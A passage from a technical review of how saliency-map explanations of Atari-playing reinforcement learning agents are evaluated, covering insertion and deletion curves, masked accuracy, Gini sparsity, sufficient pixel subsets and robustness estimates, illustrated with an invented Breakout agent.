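For the invented agent, we can reveal one region per step. SARFA ranks the ball first and scores the other three regions 0. The actor formula of Greydanus and colleagues ranks the score counter first, then the ball, the bricks and the background. The table gives the output at each step. The Q-value of left is divided by 5, its value on the whole frame.

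| Output and order | Masked | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | Whole frame | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of left, SARFA | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Probability of left, Greydanus | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Q-value of left, SARFA, counter second | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.725 |
| Q-value of left, SARFA, counter last | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.425 |
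| Q-value of left, Greydanus | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.775 |

SARFA scores better when we measure the probability of left, and the method of Greydanus and colleagues scores better when we measure the Q-value of left, even though the maps are the same in both tests. The score counter raises the Q-value more than the ball does but doesn't change the probability, so each test favours the map that reflects the quantity being measured. Deletion produces the same two rankings. For the probability, SARFA's area under the deletion curve is between 0.32 and 0.36 and the other method's is 0.42, where lower is better.

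The Q-value result for SARFA also depends heavily on how the program breaks ties. SARFA's map gives the last three regions equal scores, but the order in which they are taken can move the area from 0.425 to 0.725. Ties are common in real maps too. LIME gives all the pixels in a superpixel the same score, and Huber and colleagues put those pixels in random order. Averaging over several random orders is better than taking tied pixels from the top left corner onwards, which would favor any method whose ties happen to lie near the top.

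To interpret an area, we need a baseline, such as the average area of a random map. Averaged over every possible order of the four regions, the area is 0.47 for the probability of left and 0.5 for the Q-value. The Greydanus order, with an area of 0.51, is barely better than a random map at finding what drives the probability. On the Q-value, SARFA does worse than a random map if its ties are broken in an unlucky order.

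### The settings behind an area

Whether a high or low deletion score is better depends on the order in which pixels are removed. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced the deletion and insertion curves, remove the most important pixels first, so a smaller area under the curve is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

Even paired insertion and deletion curves can use different reference values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the original insertion curve as starting from a blurred picture and the original deletion curve as setting pixels to zero. A method's two scores can therefore disagree because of the reference values rather than the map.

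The step size mainly affects how much computation the test takes. Zuo and colleagues' published procedure changes one pixel at a time and runs the agent after each change, which takes about 7,000 forward passes per curve for an 84 × 84 frame. Huber and colleagues revealed 84 pixels at a time, so a curve took 84 steps. Larger steps make it harder to distinguish maps that agree on the important region but rank its pixels differently.

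For a DQN agent, the user also has to decide which output to record. Huber and colleagues ran the test once with the chosen action's Q-value, to measure how well the map captures the state value, and once with that action's advantage over the average Q-value. For the invented agent, the advantage of left is 1 when the ball is visible and 0 otherwise. With this output, insertion in SARFA's order gives an area of 0.875, compared with 0.625 for the Greydanus order and 0.5 for a random map, and ties no longer matter.

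Q-values vary so much between frames that a few frames can dominate the average. The Pac-Man agent's Q-values were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. Huber and colleagues tried three ways of handling this on 28 versions of occlusion to see which gave the smallest standard deviation over 1,000 states. For the Q-value, the standard deviation was 5.2 to 10.2 with no adjustment and 1.1 to 2.1 when they divided every output by the output on the whole frame. Rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1 was worse, with standard deviations of up to 48.6 for the Q-value and 165 for the advantage.

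They traced this to states in which the agent gave the fully masked frame a higher Q-value than the whole frame. Suppose the masked frame has a Q-value of 4 and the whole frame 3. If revealing the best pixels raises the Q-value from 4 to 5, the rescaled curve falls from 0 to −1. When the two frames have nearly equal Q-values, the formula divides by a number close to zero. Huber and colleagues therefore divided the Q-value by its value on the whole frame and did not rescale the advantage.

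*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) deals with a similar problem in networks that detect pedestrians. The deletion area depends on how strongly the network initially detected the person, and dividing by that strength is unstable when the detection is weak. The paper instead groups pictures by initial detection strength and compares only pictures in the same group. The same method could test whether an agent's maps are less faithful in a new level of a game, by comparing frames from the old and new levels on which the agent was equally sure of its action.

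### Masked accuracy

Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels. Masked accuracy, the "same action" figure in the ablations of VisionMask, uses the map as it stands. Zuo and colleagues compute it over N test frames as

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[π(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ′)]

Here π(s) is the action the agent takes on frame s, and sᵢ′ is frame sᵢ masked with its map in the same way as in VisionMask's training. The bracketed expression is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise.

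The invented agent still goes left when only the ball is visible. When only the score counter is visible, its Q-values are 3, 2 and 4, so it goes right. The Q-value for left is higher with only the counter than with only the ball, so the insertion test on the Q-value ranked the counter first. But the counter fails on masked accuracy because the agent no longer goes left.

A map that marks every pixel always preserves the agent's action, so accuracy should be reported with the size of the marked area. An empty map can also preserve the action. The invented agent goes right on a blank screen, so an empty map scores as correct on every frame where the agent would have gone right anyway. Two fair baselines are the accuracy with the frame fully masked and the accuracy with the same number of pixels visible in random places.

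The brightness of the map also matters, because most maps contain values between 0 and 1. SARFA gives the invented agent's ball a score of 0.48. If we use that map directly as a mask, the ball is 48 per cent visible and the Q-values are 0.96, −0.52 and 1, so the agent goes right and the map fails. Rescaling the map first so that its highest score is 1 makes the agent go left, and the map passes.

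In Zuo and colleagues' tests on Super Mario Bros, the maps of SARFA and of Greydanus and colleagues each preserved the action on only 16.9 per cent of frames, barely above the 14 per cent expected from guessing among seven actions. The test uses the saliency scores without rescaling them, so these figures may be low because the maps were too dim rather than wrong. RISE preserved the action on 80.5 per cent of frames, but its maps were almost uniform, so they faded the whole frame by a similar amount and left everything faintly visible.

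Fixing the number of visible pixels avoids both problems. *What Pixels Are Enough?* tests whether the top 10 or 20 per cent of pixels are sufficient. For a game with small objects, it may be better to leave only the top 1 or 2 per cent fully visible and fully mask the rest.

### Five methods on four Atari games

In their 2022 insertion test, Huber and colleagues used the same four DQN agents and 1,000 states per game as in the randomisation test. They masked pixels with black in one version and with noise (a random value for each pixel) in the other. They left out deletion because hiding important pixels is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

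Choosing a method's settings by eye might produce maps that look right but are wrong. Huber and colleagues scored each of their 4,918 combinations of settings on how well its maps did in the insertion test, counting both outputs and both kinds of masking. Running the search on all the states would have taken too long, so they looked for ten states that could stand in for 1,000. Of the 22 sets they tried, the best consisted of states chosen to be as different from one another as possible. It gave nearly the same ranking of 28 versions of occlusion as the full 1,000 states did, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.96.

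Their limit of about three seconds per map lowered some methods' scores. SARFA scored 7.03 on their combined scale at its best setting, black circles one pixel in radius, but this took 12 seconds. They used a radius of two pixels instead, which scored 1.46. Occlusion scored 6.76 with one-pixel patches and 2.33 with 2 × 2 patches. The results therefore compare maps that are quick to compute, and someone who needs to explain only a few frames could get better maps from slower settings.

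The table shows the best of the five methods in each test, with the average area for its maps and for random maps.

| Game and output | Best, black masking | Random map | Best, noise masking | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | Occlusion, 3.08 | 0.53 | RISE, 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | SARFA, 1.70 | 0.06 | RISE, −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Breakout, Q-value | LIME, 7.48 | 2.13 | LIME, −0.48 | −2.21 |
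| Breakout, advantage | LIME, 0.71 | 0.07 | RISE, 0.85 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | Occlusion, 5.65 | 0.51 | RISE, 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Frostbite, advantage | SARFA, 1.22 | 0.16 | Greydanus, 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | LIME, 1.11 | 0.56 | RISE, −0.39 | −1.10 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | SARFA, 0.59 | 0.13 | LIME, 0.87 | 0.89 |

Under black masking, SARFA was best for the advantage in every game except Breakout. Huber and colleagues name occlusion as the best method for the state value, though occlusion and LIME each led in two of the four games. On the invented agent, SARFA likewise wins when the output excludes the state value and loses when the output includes it.

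Under noise masking, no method beat a random map for the advantage in Frostbite or Space Invaders. The random maps scored better by only 0.02 in both games. With standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2 over 1,000 states, the averages are uncertain by at least 0.04 and 0.13, so these are ties. The test therefore gave no evidence that any of the maps was faithful.

However, the poor scores were partly due to a mismatch between how the maps and the tests hid pixels. Huber and colleagues had made the SARFA and occlusion maps with black masking, so they made new ones with a blur for SARFA and grey patches for occlusion. In the noise test, SARFA's score for the advantage in Frostbite rose from 0.20 to 0.73, and occlusion's score for the Q-value in Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98. In the black test, however, the grey occlusion maps now did slightly worse than random maps on the Q-value in all four games.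 A method can therefore look excellent or useless depending on whether the test hides pixels in a similar way.

Some of the scores are also surprisingly high. Huber and colleagues divided the Q-value by its value on the whole frame, so a map that restored the full output immediately would score about 1. If the area is the average over the steps, as the Space Invaders scores suggest, occlusion's 5.65 in Frostbite means that the agent's Q-values for partly hidden frames were, on average, several times its Q-value for the whole frame. Scores somewhat above 1 are expected, because the insertion test leaves objects that lower the Q-value hidden until the end. But a factor of five suggests that the agent was reacting to how strange the frames looked, or that dividing by small Q-values inflated the average. In either case, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful map.

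Huber and colleagues concluded that each method answers a narrower question than "What mattered most to the agent's decision?" In Pac-Man, for example, the background is black, so masking an object with black deletes it. SARFA with black masking therefore shows which objects had to be present for the agent to choose its action.

### Testing the tests

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychology, where researchers also have to judge a test without knowing the right answers. They asked whether a metric is at least consistent, in three respects:

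- Do different images lead to the same ranking of saliency methods?
- Do different methods get their high and low scores on the same images?
- Do different metrics agree about the same method?

By this standard, they found insertion and deletion scores unreliable and sensitive to details such as the reference value. They advised researchers to use several versions of a metric and find out why they disagree. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a valid metric. For example, a metric that gave the same ranking for every agent would be perfectly consistent, but it would not measure whether the maps are faithful to the agent.

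The averages from Huber and colleagues fail the third check badly in Pac-Man. They cover seven versions of the methods, because LIME appears with three ways of dividing up the frame. The rank correlation between the black test and the noise test in Pac-Man is −0.79 for the Q-value and −0.93 for the advantage. Each test nearly reverses the other's ranking, which someone who ran only one of them would not discover. In Breakout, the two tests agree moderately on the Q-value, with a correlation of 0.57.

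Averages over frames can hide disagreement between frames. If SARFA does better than occlusion on 550 frames and worse on 450, it may have the higher average, but that average is a poor guide to which map to trust on a given frame. Reporting the share of frames on which each method beats a random map would show this, and would also prevent a few frames with huge Q-values from deciding the result.

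A good insertion score doesn't show that the network processes the visible pixels in the same way as the whole image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the network may reach the same output through different internal computations. The paper tests this by optimising maps directly for a good insertion score and then examining the network's hidden layers. This possibility matters most for trained masks like those of Zuo and colleagues, because their training rewards preserving the agent's action regardless of how the network computes it.

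### Reconstructing the action from the map

The insertion test measures one action's output. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested instead whether the maps for all the actions together are enough to predict what the agent will do. The procedure needs no masking beyond what the method itself uses:

1. Compute a map for every action.
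2. Assign each feature of the frame, such as a piece of food in Pac-Man, to the action for which it has the highest score.
3. Count the features assigned to each action, giving more weight to those near the player or ignoring distant ones.
4. Predict the action with the highest count.

The agreement score is the share of frames on which the prediction matches the agent's real action. In Pac-Man, distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the feature, and in Breakout it is one plus the number of bricks in the way. Chen and colleagues included distance because many maps gave high scores to food on the far side of the maze. When they removed features at various distances from the Pac-Man agent, its action rarely changed if the features were far away.

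They compared occlusion, SARFA, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. These are the scores when the count ignored features beyond a cut-off distance:

| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man on a grid | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Pac-Man from images | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
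| Breakout | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In the simplified Pac-Man, the agent receives a grid with the exact position of every object. Occlusion predicted two thirds of the agent's moves, while the gradient methods did little better than guessing among four directions. Chen and colleagues suspected that SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did poorly because they run the network on meaningless inputs, such as a grid with half a pellet. Occlusion also worked better when they measured the probability of the action instead of its Q-value.

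With images, however, even the best method predicted fewer than half of the moves. The result also depends on the counting rule. In Space Invaders, plain gradients did best with a cut-off distance, but SmoothGrad did best when the weight of a feature faded gradually. The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic because they use the cut-off that gave the highest score.

A low score does not necessarily mean that the maps are wrong. Occlusion attributes the invented agent's Q-values perfectly. The ball adds most to left, so it counts for left, and the bricks add most to stay, so they count for stay. The score counter and the background favour no action. Left and stay therefore get one count each, and the prediction depends on whether the ball or the bricks are nearer to the paddle. The agent goes left because of the sizes of the contributions, which the procedure discards. Agreement therefore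 tests the map and the counting rule together, and a high score is more informative than a low one.

### Removing pixels without making strange frames

Insertion, deletion and masked accuracy have the same weakness as perturbation maps. The agent may react to how unusual a masked frame looks rather than to the missing information. Most work on separating these two effects concerns classifiers.

ROAR, a test by Hooker and co-authors, removes the pixels that a saliency method scores highest from the training pictures and trains the network again. Because the new network has learned from pictures with missing pixels, any remaining loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings in this test. Applying ROAR to an agent would require training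 a new agent for every method and every number of removed pixels, and each new agent might learn to play differently from the one the map explains.

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the shape of a removed region can reveal what was in it. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a ball and the tester paints them black on a light background, the image now shows a black ball in the same place. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits a later test, ROAD, with discovering this problem and replacing retraining with a better way to fill in the missing pixels. ROAD sets each one to a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so a small removed region blends into its surroundings. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) still uses this method, and removes pixels in two orders, from most to least important and from least to most.

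ROAD's way of filling in removed pixels should suit many game frames. Removing a ball from a plain background in every frame of the stack gives a result that looks like a moment when the ball was elsewhere. Large objects are harder to remove, since the average of the pixels around a wall of bricks looks like neither a wall nor a convincing gap.

Image generators can fill larger holes. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a version of Stable Diffusion that fills in missing parts of a picture, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* generates a new input without the marked content. Ordinary image generators are trained mainly on photographs and artwork, so an Atari frame would probably need one trained on recordings of the game. The tester would also have to check that the generator doesn't paint the ball back in, because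 the agent would then keep its action even though the map had marked the right place.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* includes a control that removes the same amount of content at random. This is easy to copy for an agent, however the removed pixels are filled. The tester can remove equally large patches from random places and fill them in the same way. If the agent changes its action about as often as when the marked pixels are removed, damage to the frame explains the changes as well as the loss of those particular pixels does.

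## Testing whether the map marks only what matters

A map that marks the entire frame passes the masked accuracy test, so a good map also has to leave out what doesn't matter. Papers usually call this specificity, but they use the word for two different properties.

Zuo and colleagues use "specificity" to mean sparseness. Puri and colleagues use it to mean that a score ignores effects shared by all the actions, and they use "relevance" to mean that a score ignores pixels that only change how the alternative actions compare with each other. A map that ignores both kinds of change is action-specific.

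A map can be sparse without being specific to the action it explains. For example, when LIME is limited to one region, its map for the invented agent marks only the score counter, which has nothing to do with going left.

A map can also be action-specific without being sparse. Suppose another agent plays a version of the game in which all four regions hold bricks. Each visible region adds 0.5 to the Q-value of left and doesn't change the other two. With everything masked, the Q-values are 0, −1 and 1 as before, so on the whole frame they are 2, −1 and 1. This brick-counting agent goes left because of all four regions together. SARFA correctly gives each region 0.20, so its map is not sparse.

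SARFA is designed to be action-specific and the method of Greydanus and colleagues is not, but neither produced consistently sparser maps when Zuo and colleagues tested them on real agents. SARFA's maps scored higher for sparseness in Ms. Pac-Man (66.5 per cent against 57.4) but lower in Enduro (77.0 against 82.9).

### The Gini index

Those percentages are values of the Gini index, which economists use to measure how unequally a population shares its wealth. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to attributions. If a few pixels hold most of the total score, the map is sparse. The calculation has four steps:

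1. Take the absolute value of each of the d scores.
2. Sort them from smallest to largest, so that v₁ is the smallest and v_d the largest.
3. Divide each score by the total, which gives its share.
4. Multiply each share by a weight that is largest for the smallest score, add up the results, double the sum and subtract it from 1:

G = 1 − 2 Σ (vₖ / total) · (d − k + ½) / d

With four regions, the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The scores in the actor map of Greydanus and colleagues, from smallest to largest, are 0, 1, 2.5 and 13.5, which total 17. Dividing the weighted sum by the total gives (0 + 0.625 + 0.94 + 1.69) / 17 = 0.19, so G is 1 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.62.

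| Map | Ball | Bricks | Score counter | Background | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Greydanus, actor | 2.5 | 1 | 13.5 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion (Q-value of left) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.55 |
| RISE (Q-value of left) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Background only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

SARFA's Gini index of 0.75 is the highest possible with four regions. Chalasani and colleagues write that a single non-zero score gives an index of 1, but their formula gives 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of scores. The difference is negligible for 7,056 pixels but large for four regions. They also describe the index as 0.5 minus the area under a curve of cumulative shares, which gives half the formula's value, so it is safer to program the formula. An empty map's scores sum to zero, so its Gini index is undefined, and such maps are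 best counted separately.

The map that marks only the background is as sparse as SARFA's, although the background has no effect on the agent. Sparseness is therefore worth measuring only for maps that have passed a test of faithfulness. In the VizDoom results of Zuo and colleagues, LIME had the sparsest maps of the six methods, at 96.4 per cent, but the worst scores on three measures of faithfulness (masked accuracy, insertion and deletion). VisionMask had the best score on all three, with a sparseness of only 47.8 per cent.

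### How processing changes the score

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) checked fifteen measures against six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, and only the Gini index had all six. These properties also make it easy to work out how processing a map changes its Gini index. None of the processing steps below adds information about the agent.

| Map of the invented agent | Change | Before | After |
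|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus, actor | Set scores below 3 to zero | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| RISE | Subtract the lowest score from every region | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | Divide every score by the highest | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | Split each region into equal pixels with the same score | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | Merge ball and background into one superpixel and average their scores | 0.55 | 0.45 |
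| Occlusion | Add four empty regions around the frame | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The threshold makes the map of Greydanus and colleagues as sparse as SARFA's, but the one region it keeps is the score counter.

Normalising a map for display by dividing by the highest score does not change the index. Stretching the scores to run from 0 to 1 can change it a great deal, because this also subtracts the lowest score. RISE is the method most affected, because its formula adds roughly the mean output to every pixel. Zuo and colleagues measured a sparseness of 2 per cent or less for RISE in all six games and concluded that its maps contain little information. Some of that result probably comes from the added mean, so subtracting the mean before computing the index would be fairer.

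Enlarging a coarse map by repeating its cells doesn't change the index, but enlarging it by blending neighbouring cells usually lowers the index. For example, a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map with one bright cell scores 0.98, and about 0.96 after enlargement with blending.

With superpixels, averaging within a patch lowers the index, while dropping all but a few patches raises it. If a map marks a share q of the frame at full strength and the rest at zero, its index is 1 − q. Zuo and colleagues attribute LIME's high scores to such all-or-nothing maps. If they are right, LIME's score of 98.3 per cent on Super Mario Bros means only that it marked 1.7 per cent of the frame on average, and that share depends on how many superpixels the user chooses to keep.

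With a trained map, the user sets the size of the marked area more directly. When VisionMask's area limit was 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, sparseness on Super Mario Bros was 79.0, 58.6 and 48.1 per cent. At all three limits, the agent kept its action on about 95 per cent of the masked frames and the deletion score was 19.5. The choice of limit therefore changed sparseness by 31 points with almost no effect on the measures of faithfulness.

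Empty space also raises the index, so scores from different games aren't comparable. Chalasani and colleagues had this problem with pictures of handwritten digits, which are mostly black and gave sparse maps for any network. They therefore reported only the difference between two networks on the same pictures. Atari frames with black backgrounds need the same kind of comparison, especially when integrated gradients is used with a black reference frame.

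### When a sparse map leaves out too much

People prefer sparse maps because they are easy to read, but an agent may depend on much of the screen. Chalasani and colleagues proved for one-layer networks that adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it, shrinks the weights of weakly informative features much more than ordinary training does. In their experiments with deeper image classifiers, adversarial training also made the maps sparser, by 0.06 to 0.08 on the Gini index. A network trained in the ordinary way may therefore use many weak cues, and a map that spreads its scores widely may be accurate.

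Some maps are sparse only because the method can't score certain things. Puri and colleagues point out that SARFA removes chess pieces one at a time, so an empty square always scores zero, even though an open line of squares is often the reason for a move.

A map that marked only one region for the brick-counting agent would have a Gini index of 0.75 but would be wrong. When the agent sees only that region, left is worth 0.5 and right is worth 1, so it goes right. It goes left if it sees any three of the four regions, but not if it sees fewer.

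### The smallest set of pixels that preserves the action

If a sparse map fails the masked accuracy test, it may mark the wrong pixels or too few of them. Finding a smallest set of pixels that preserves the action helps to tell which. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call this a sufficient input subset and look for it as follows:

1. Start with the whole frame and choose an output f and a threshold. For an agent, f could be the Q-value of the chosen action minus that of the best alternative, which must stay above zero.
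2. Mask each visible pixel in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves f highest.
3. Repeat until nothing is visible, and record the order.
4. Starting from the empty frame, restore the pixels in reverse order until f passes the threshold. The visible pixels are the set.
5. Mask that set in the original frame and search the rest for another one. Stop when the remaining pixels no longer produce the action.

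The search doesn't stop as soon as f first falls below the threshold, because f may rise again when more pixels disappear.

For the invented agent, the procedure returns only the ball. For the version with the shadow, it returns two sets, the ball and the shadow. For the brick-counting agent, it returns three regions, which shows that a one-region map marks too little. The fourth region matters as much as the others, but the procedure leaves it out because the sets may not overlap and one region isn't enough by itself. On any frame where the invented agent goes right, the procedure returns nothing, since the agent also goes right on a blank screen. Carter and colleagues accept this for decisions that a model reaches by default.

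Finding one sufficient set among the 7,056 pixel positions of an Atari frame takes about 25 million forward passes. Dividing the frame into 49 patches reduces this to 1,225. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) made the search practical for large images by using the gradient to choose many pixels to mask at each step. If each step masks 84 pixels, an Atari frame needs 84 steps. The resulting set is always sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

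Their results also show that a small set needs careful interpretation. For classifiers of small photographs, less than 5 per cent of the pixels was enough on average to keep the original label with 99 per cent confidence. The pixels looked like scattered dots, and people couldn't tell what they showed. The sets also depended heavily on the individual network. One network classified its own 5 per cent subsets with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained on the same pictures, was only 25.8 per cent accurate on them.

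Carter and colleagues argue that the dots are real statistical patterns in the pictures, because new networks trained only on such subsets did almost as well as networks trained on whole images. However, the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so the new networks may have learned partly from which pixels were visible, as the predictor in L2X did.

A small sufficient set shows what is enough to preserve the agent's action, but it doesn't show what the agent uses when it sees the whole frame. For game frames, it is safer to search over objects or patches than over single pixels, and to check that the set still preserves the action when the rest of the frame is filled with a different reference value.

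One can also search in the opposite direction, for the smallest change that alters the agent's action. *STACHE* (2025) defines a minimal counterfactual state as the closest state in which the agent takes a different action. For the agent with the shadow, the smallest removal that changes the action includes both the ball and the shadow, so a map that marks only the ball is incomplete, even though it is sparse and sufficient. Carter and colleagues warn that searching for a small removal that changes the decision can turn up meaningless patterns that happen to disrupt the network. *STACHE* considers only states from the agent's state space, which should reduce this risk compared with arbitrary masks.

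### Comparing the maps for two actions

A direct test of whether a map is action-specific is to make maps for two different actions on the same frame, with the same settings, and compare them. Sparseness and sufficient sets don't show this. The test doesn't require changing the network's weights. The reasons for the two actions should differ in the chosen frame, as they do for moving left and moving right when the ball is far to the left. "Jump right" and "run right" may have similar maps because the reasons for them are similar.

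Puri and colleagues show such a comparison for the three best moves in a chess position. SARFA marks the pawn on g7 for a queen move that protects it, but not for the other two moves. This is only one hand-picked position, but the result is easy to check against the board.

Occlusion of the invented agent's Q-values does badly on this test. For the ball, bricks, score counter and background, it gives 2, 0, 3 and 0 when the action is left and 1, 1, 3 and 0 when it is stay. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.83, mostly because the score counter ranks highest in both. Subtracting the average Q-value over the three actions changes the values to 1, 0, 0 and 0 for left and 0, 1, 0 and 0 for stay, and the correlation falls to −0.33. The actor formula of Greydanus and colleagues always fails the test because it produces a single map for all the actions.

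*When Explanations Lie* (2019) ran this test on image classifiers, comparing the map for the correct label with the map for a random one. For one group of propagation methods, the two maps were almost identical, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The first group includes the z⁺-rule, which the paper calls LRP-α1β0. As these methods pass relevance down through the layers, the relevance vectors for different outputs become nearly parallel, so hardly any information about the chosen output reaches the pixels. LRP-argmax uses the z⁺-rule in its fully connected layers, which may be why Huber found that its maps reflected those layers too little.

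A large difference between two maps doesn't prove that they are action-specific, since two maps of random noise also differ. Methods that use random masks therefore need a baseline, such as the difference between two maps of the same action from separate runs. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) found another problem when measuring the average distance between maps for two labels. One method gave identical maps for some pictures, but for others it gave a blank map for one label because that label's output was negative, and these blank maps produced large distances. Q-values can also be negative, so blank maps should be left out of the average.

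A stronger version of the test is to show the agent the frame through each map, as Stalder and colleagues did with cats and dogs. SARFA marks the ball for left and, if we set negative scores to zero, only the bricks for stay. Left has a probability of 0.67 when the agent sees only the ball and 0.33 when it sees only the bricks. Stay has a probability of 0.09 with only the ball and 0.33 with only the bricks. Each action is therefore more likely through its own map, as the test requires. VisionMask is trained to do almost the same thing, so a good result is weaker evidence for VisionMask than for a method without such training.

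## Testing whether the map holds under small changes to the frame

To test a map's robustness, researchers alter the frame a little, make a new map and measure how much it has changed.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

The usual measure comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. For a frame x, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a radius ε and sample frames x′ within that distance of x.
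2. Compute the map M for x and for each x′.
3. For each x′, divide the change in the map by the change in the frame.
4. Take the largest ratio.

L(x) = max ‖M(x) − M(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the map changes by 0.2 when the frame changes by 0.05, the ratio is 4. The paper prints "argmax" where it should print "max". "Argmax" would return the neighbouring frame, but the paper's results are ratios.

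Sampling can miss the small change to the frame that disturbs the map most, so it gives only a lower limit on the map's instability, and a longer search can only raise that estimate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 map computations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The smaller number may have made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are.

The number 4 means little by itself. If the program stores brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same frame change is 12.75 and the ratio falls to 0.016. If the game awards ten times as many points, a map of Q-values changes by 2 and the ratio rises to 40. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that the estimate is unitless and has no ideal value, so they only use it to compare methods, which requires putting all the maps on the same scale first.

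The size of the neighbourhood can matter more than the method. In the saturated version of the invented agent, the ball has its full effect as soon as it is half visible. If the ball is 60 per cent visible and its visibility can vary by 0.05, its gradient stays at 0 and the estimate is 0. If its visibility can vary by 0.2, some neighbours fall just below one half, where the gradient is 4. The gradient map then changes by 4 for a frame change of barely more than 0.1, so the estimate is almost 40. For occlusion, the estimate over the same neighbourhood is 2.

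A radius of 0.1 can limit either the change to each input number or the Euclidean distance between the original and changed inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the first meaning and let every number vary by up to 0.1. Under the second, a change spread evenly over the 28,224 numbers of an Atari frame stack alters each by at most 0.0006, which is less than one grey level.

The type of change matters too. Noise on the ball changes the invented agent's map, but noise on the background does not, because the background has no effect on the agent. Moving a white ball of 2 × 2 pixels one pixel sideways on a black screen changes the frame by 2 in Euclidean distance, while brightening all 7,056 pixels by 0.01 changes it by 0.84. A map that marks exactly the ball also changes by 2 when the ball moves, so its ratio of map change to frame change is 1.

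A map that never changes scores a perfect 0, so a lower estimate isn't always better.

### Three reasons why a map changes

A map can be unstable because the method is noisy. RISE and LIME draw random masks, so two runs on the same frame give different maps. Dividing the change in the map by the change in the frame then gives an estimate with no upper limit, because the maps still differ however small the frame change is. Using the same masks for both frames removes this effect.

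A method without randomness can be erratic too, as the jump in the saturated ball's gradient shows. *SmoothGrad* averages such jumps away, and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's ratio can't exceed the network's largest gradient divided by 2σ. For the saturated ball with σ = 0.2, the limit is 10. Increasing σ lowers the limit without making the map more faithful.

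The agent may also be close to changing its action. On a frame without bricks, the invented agent's Q-values are 3 + 2v for left, 2 + v for stay and 4 for right, where v is the visibility of the ball. It goes left if v is above one half and right if v is below. Suppose that v falls from 0.52 to 0.48:

| Visibility of the ball | Chosen action | Ball's occlusion score for the chosen action | Ball's occlusion score for left |
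|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | Left | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.48 | Right | 0 | 0.96 |

A frame change of 0.04 changes the map for the chosen action by 1.04, a ratio of 26. Both maps are correct, but one is for left and the other is for right. The ball raises the Q-value of left and has no effect on the Q-value of right, so a map that stayed the same would be wrong about one of the two actions. If both maps are computed for left, the ratio is only 2.

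The altered frame may be unlike anything in the agent's training. Greydanus and colleagues warn that changing a frame in the direction of the gradient tends to move it away from realistic images. A search for the worst neighbour can do the same, and how the agent chooses an action on such a frame may have little to do with how it chooses during normal play. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also define a version of the estimate that takes neighbours only from a set of real examples. This suits games well, because a recording contains many frames that differ only slightly.

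They also argue that whether a map should be steadier than the model it explains depends on the map's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence, including background noise that matters in one input and not in the next, while someone studying the subject matter itself needs the influences that persist. Checking an agent for faults is a form of debugging, so a map that smooths out the agent's erratic responses would hide the faults.

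### Keeping only neighbours on which the agent behaves the same

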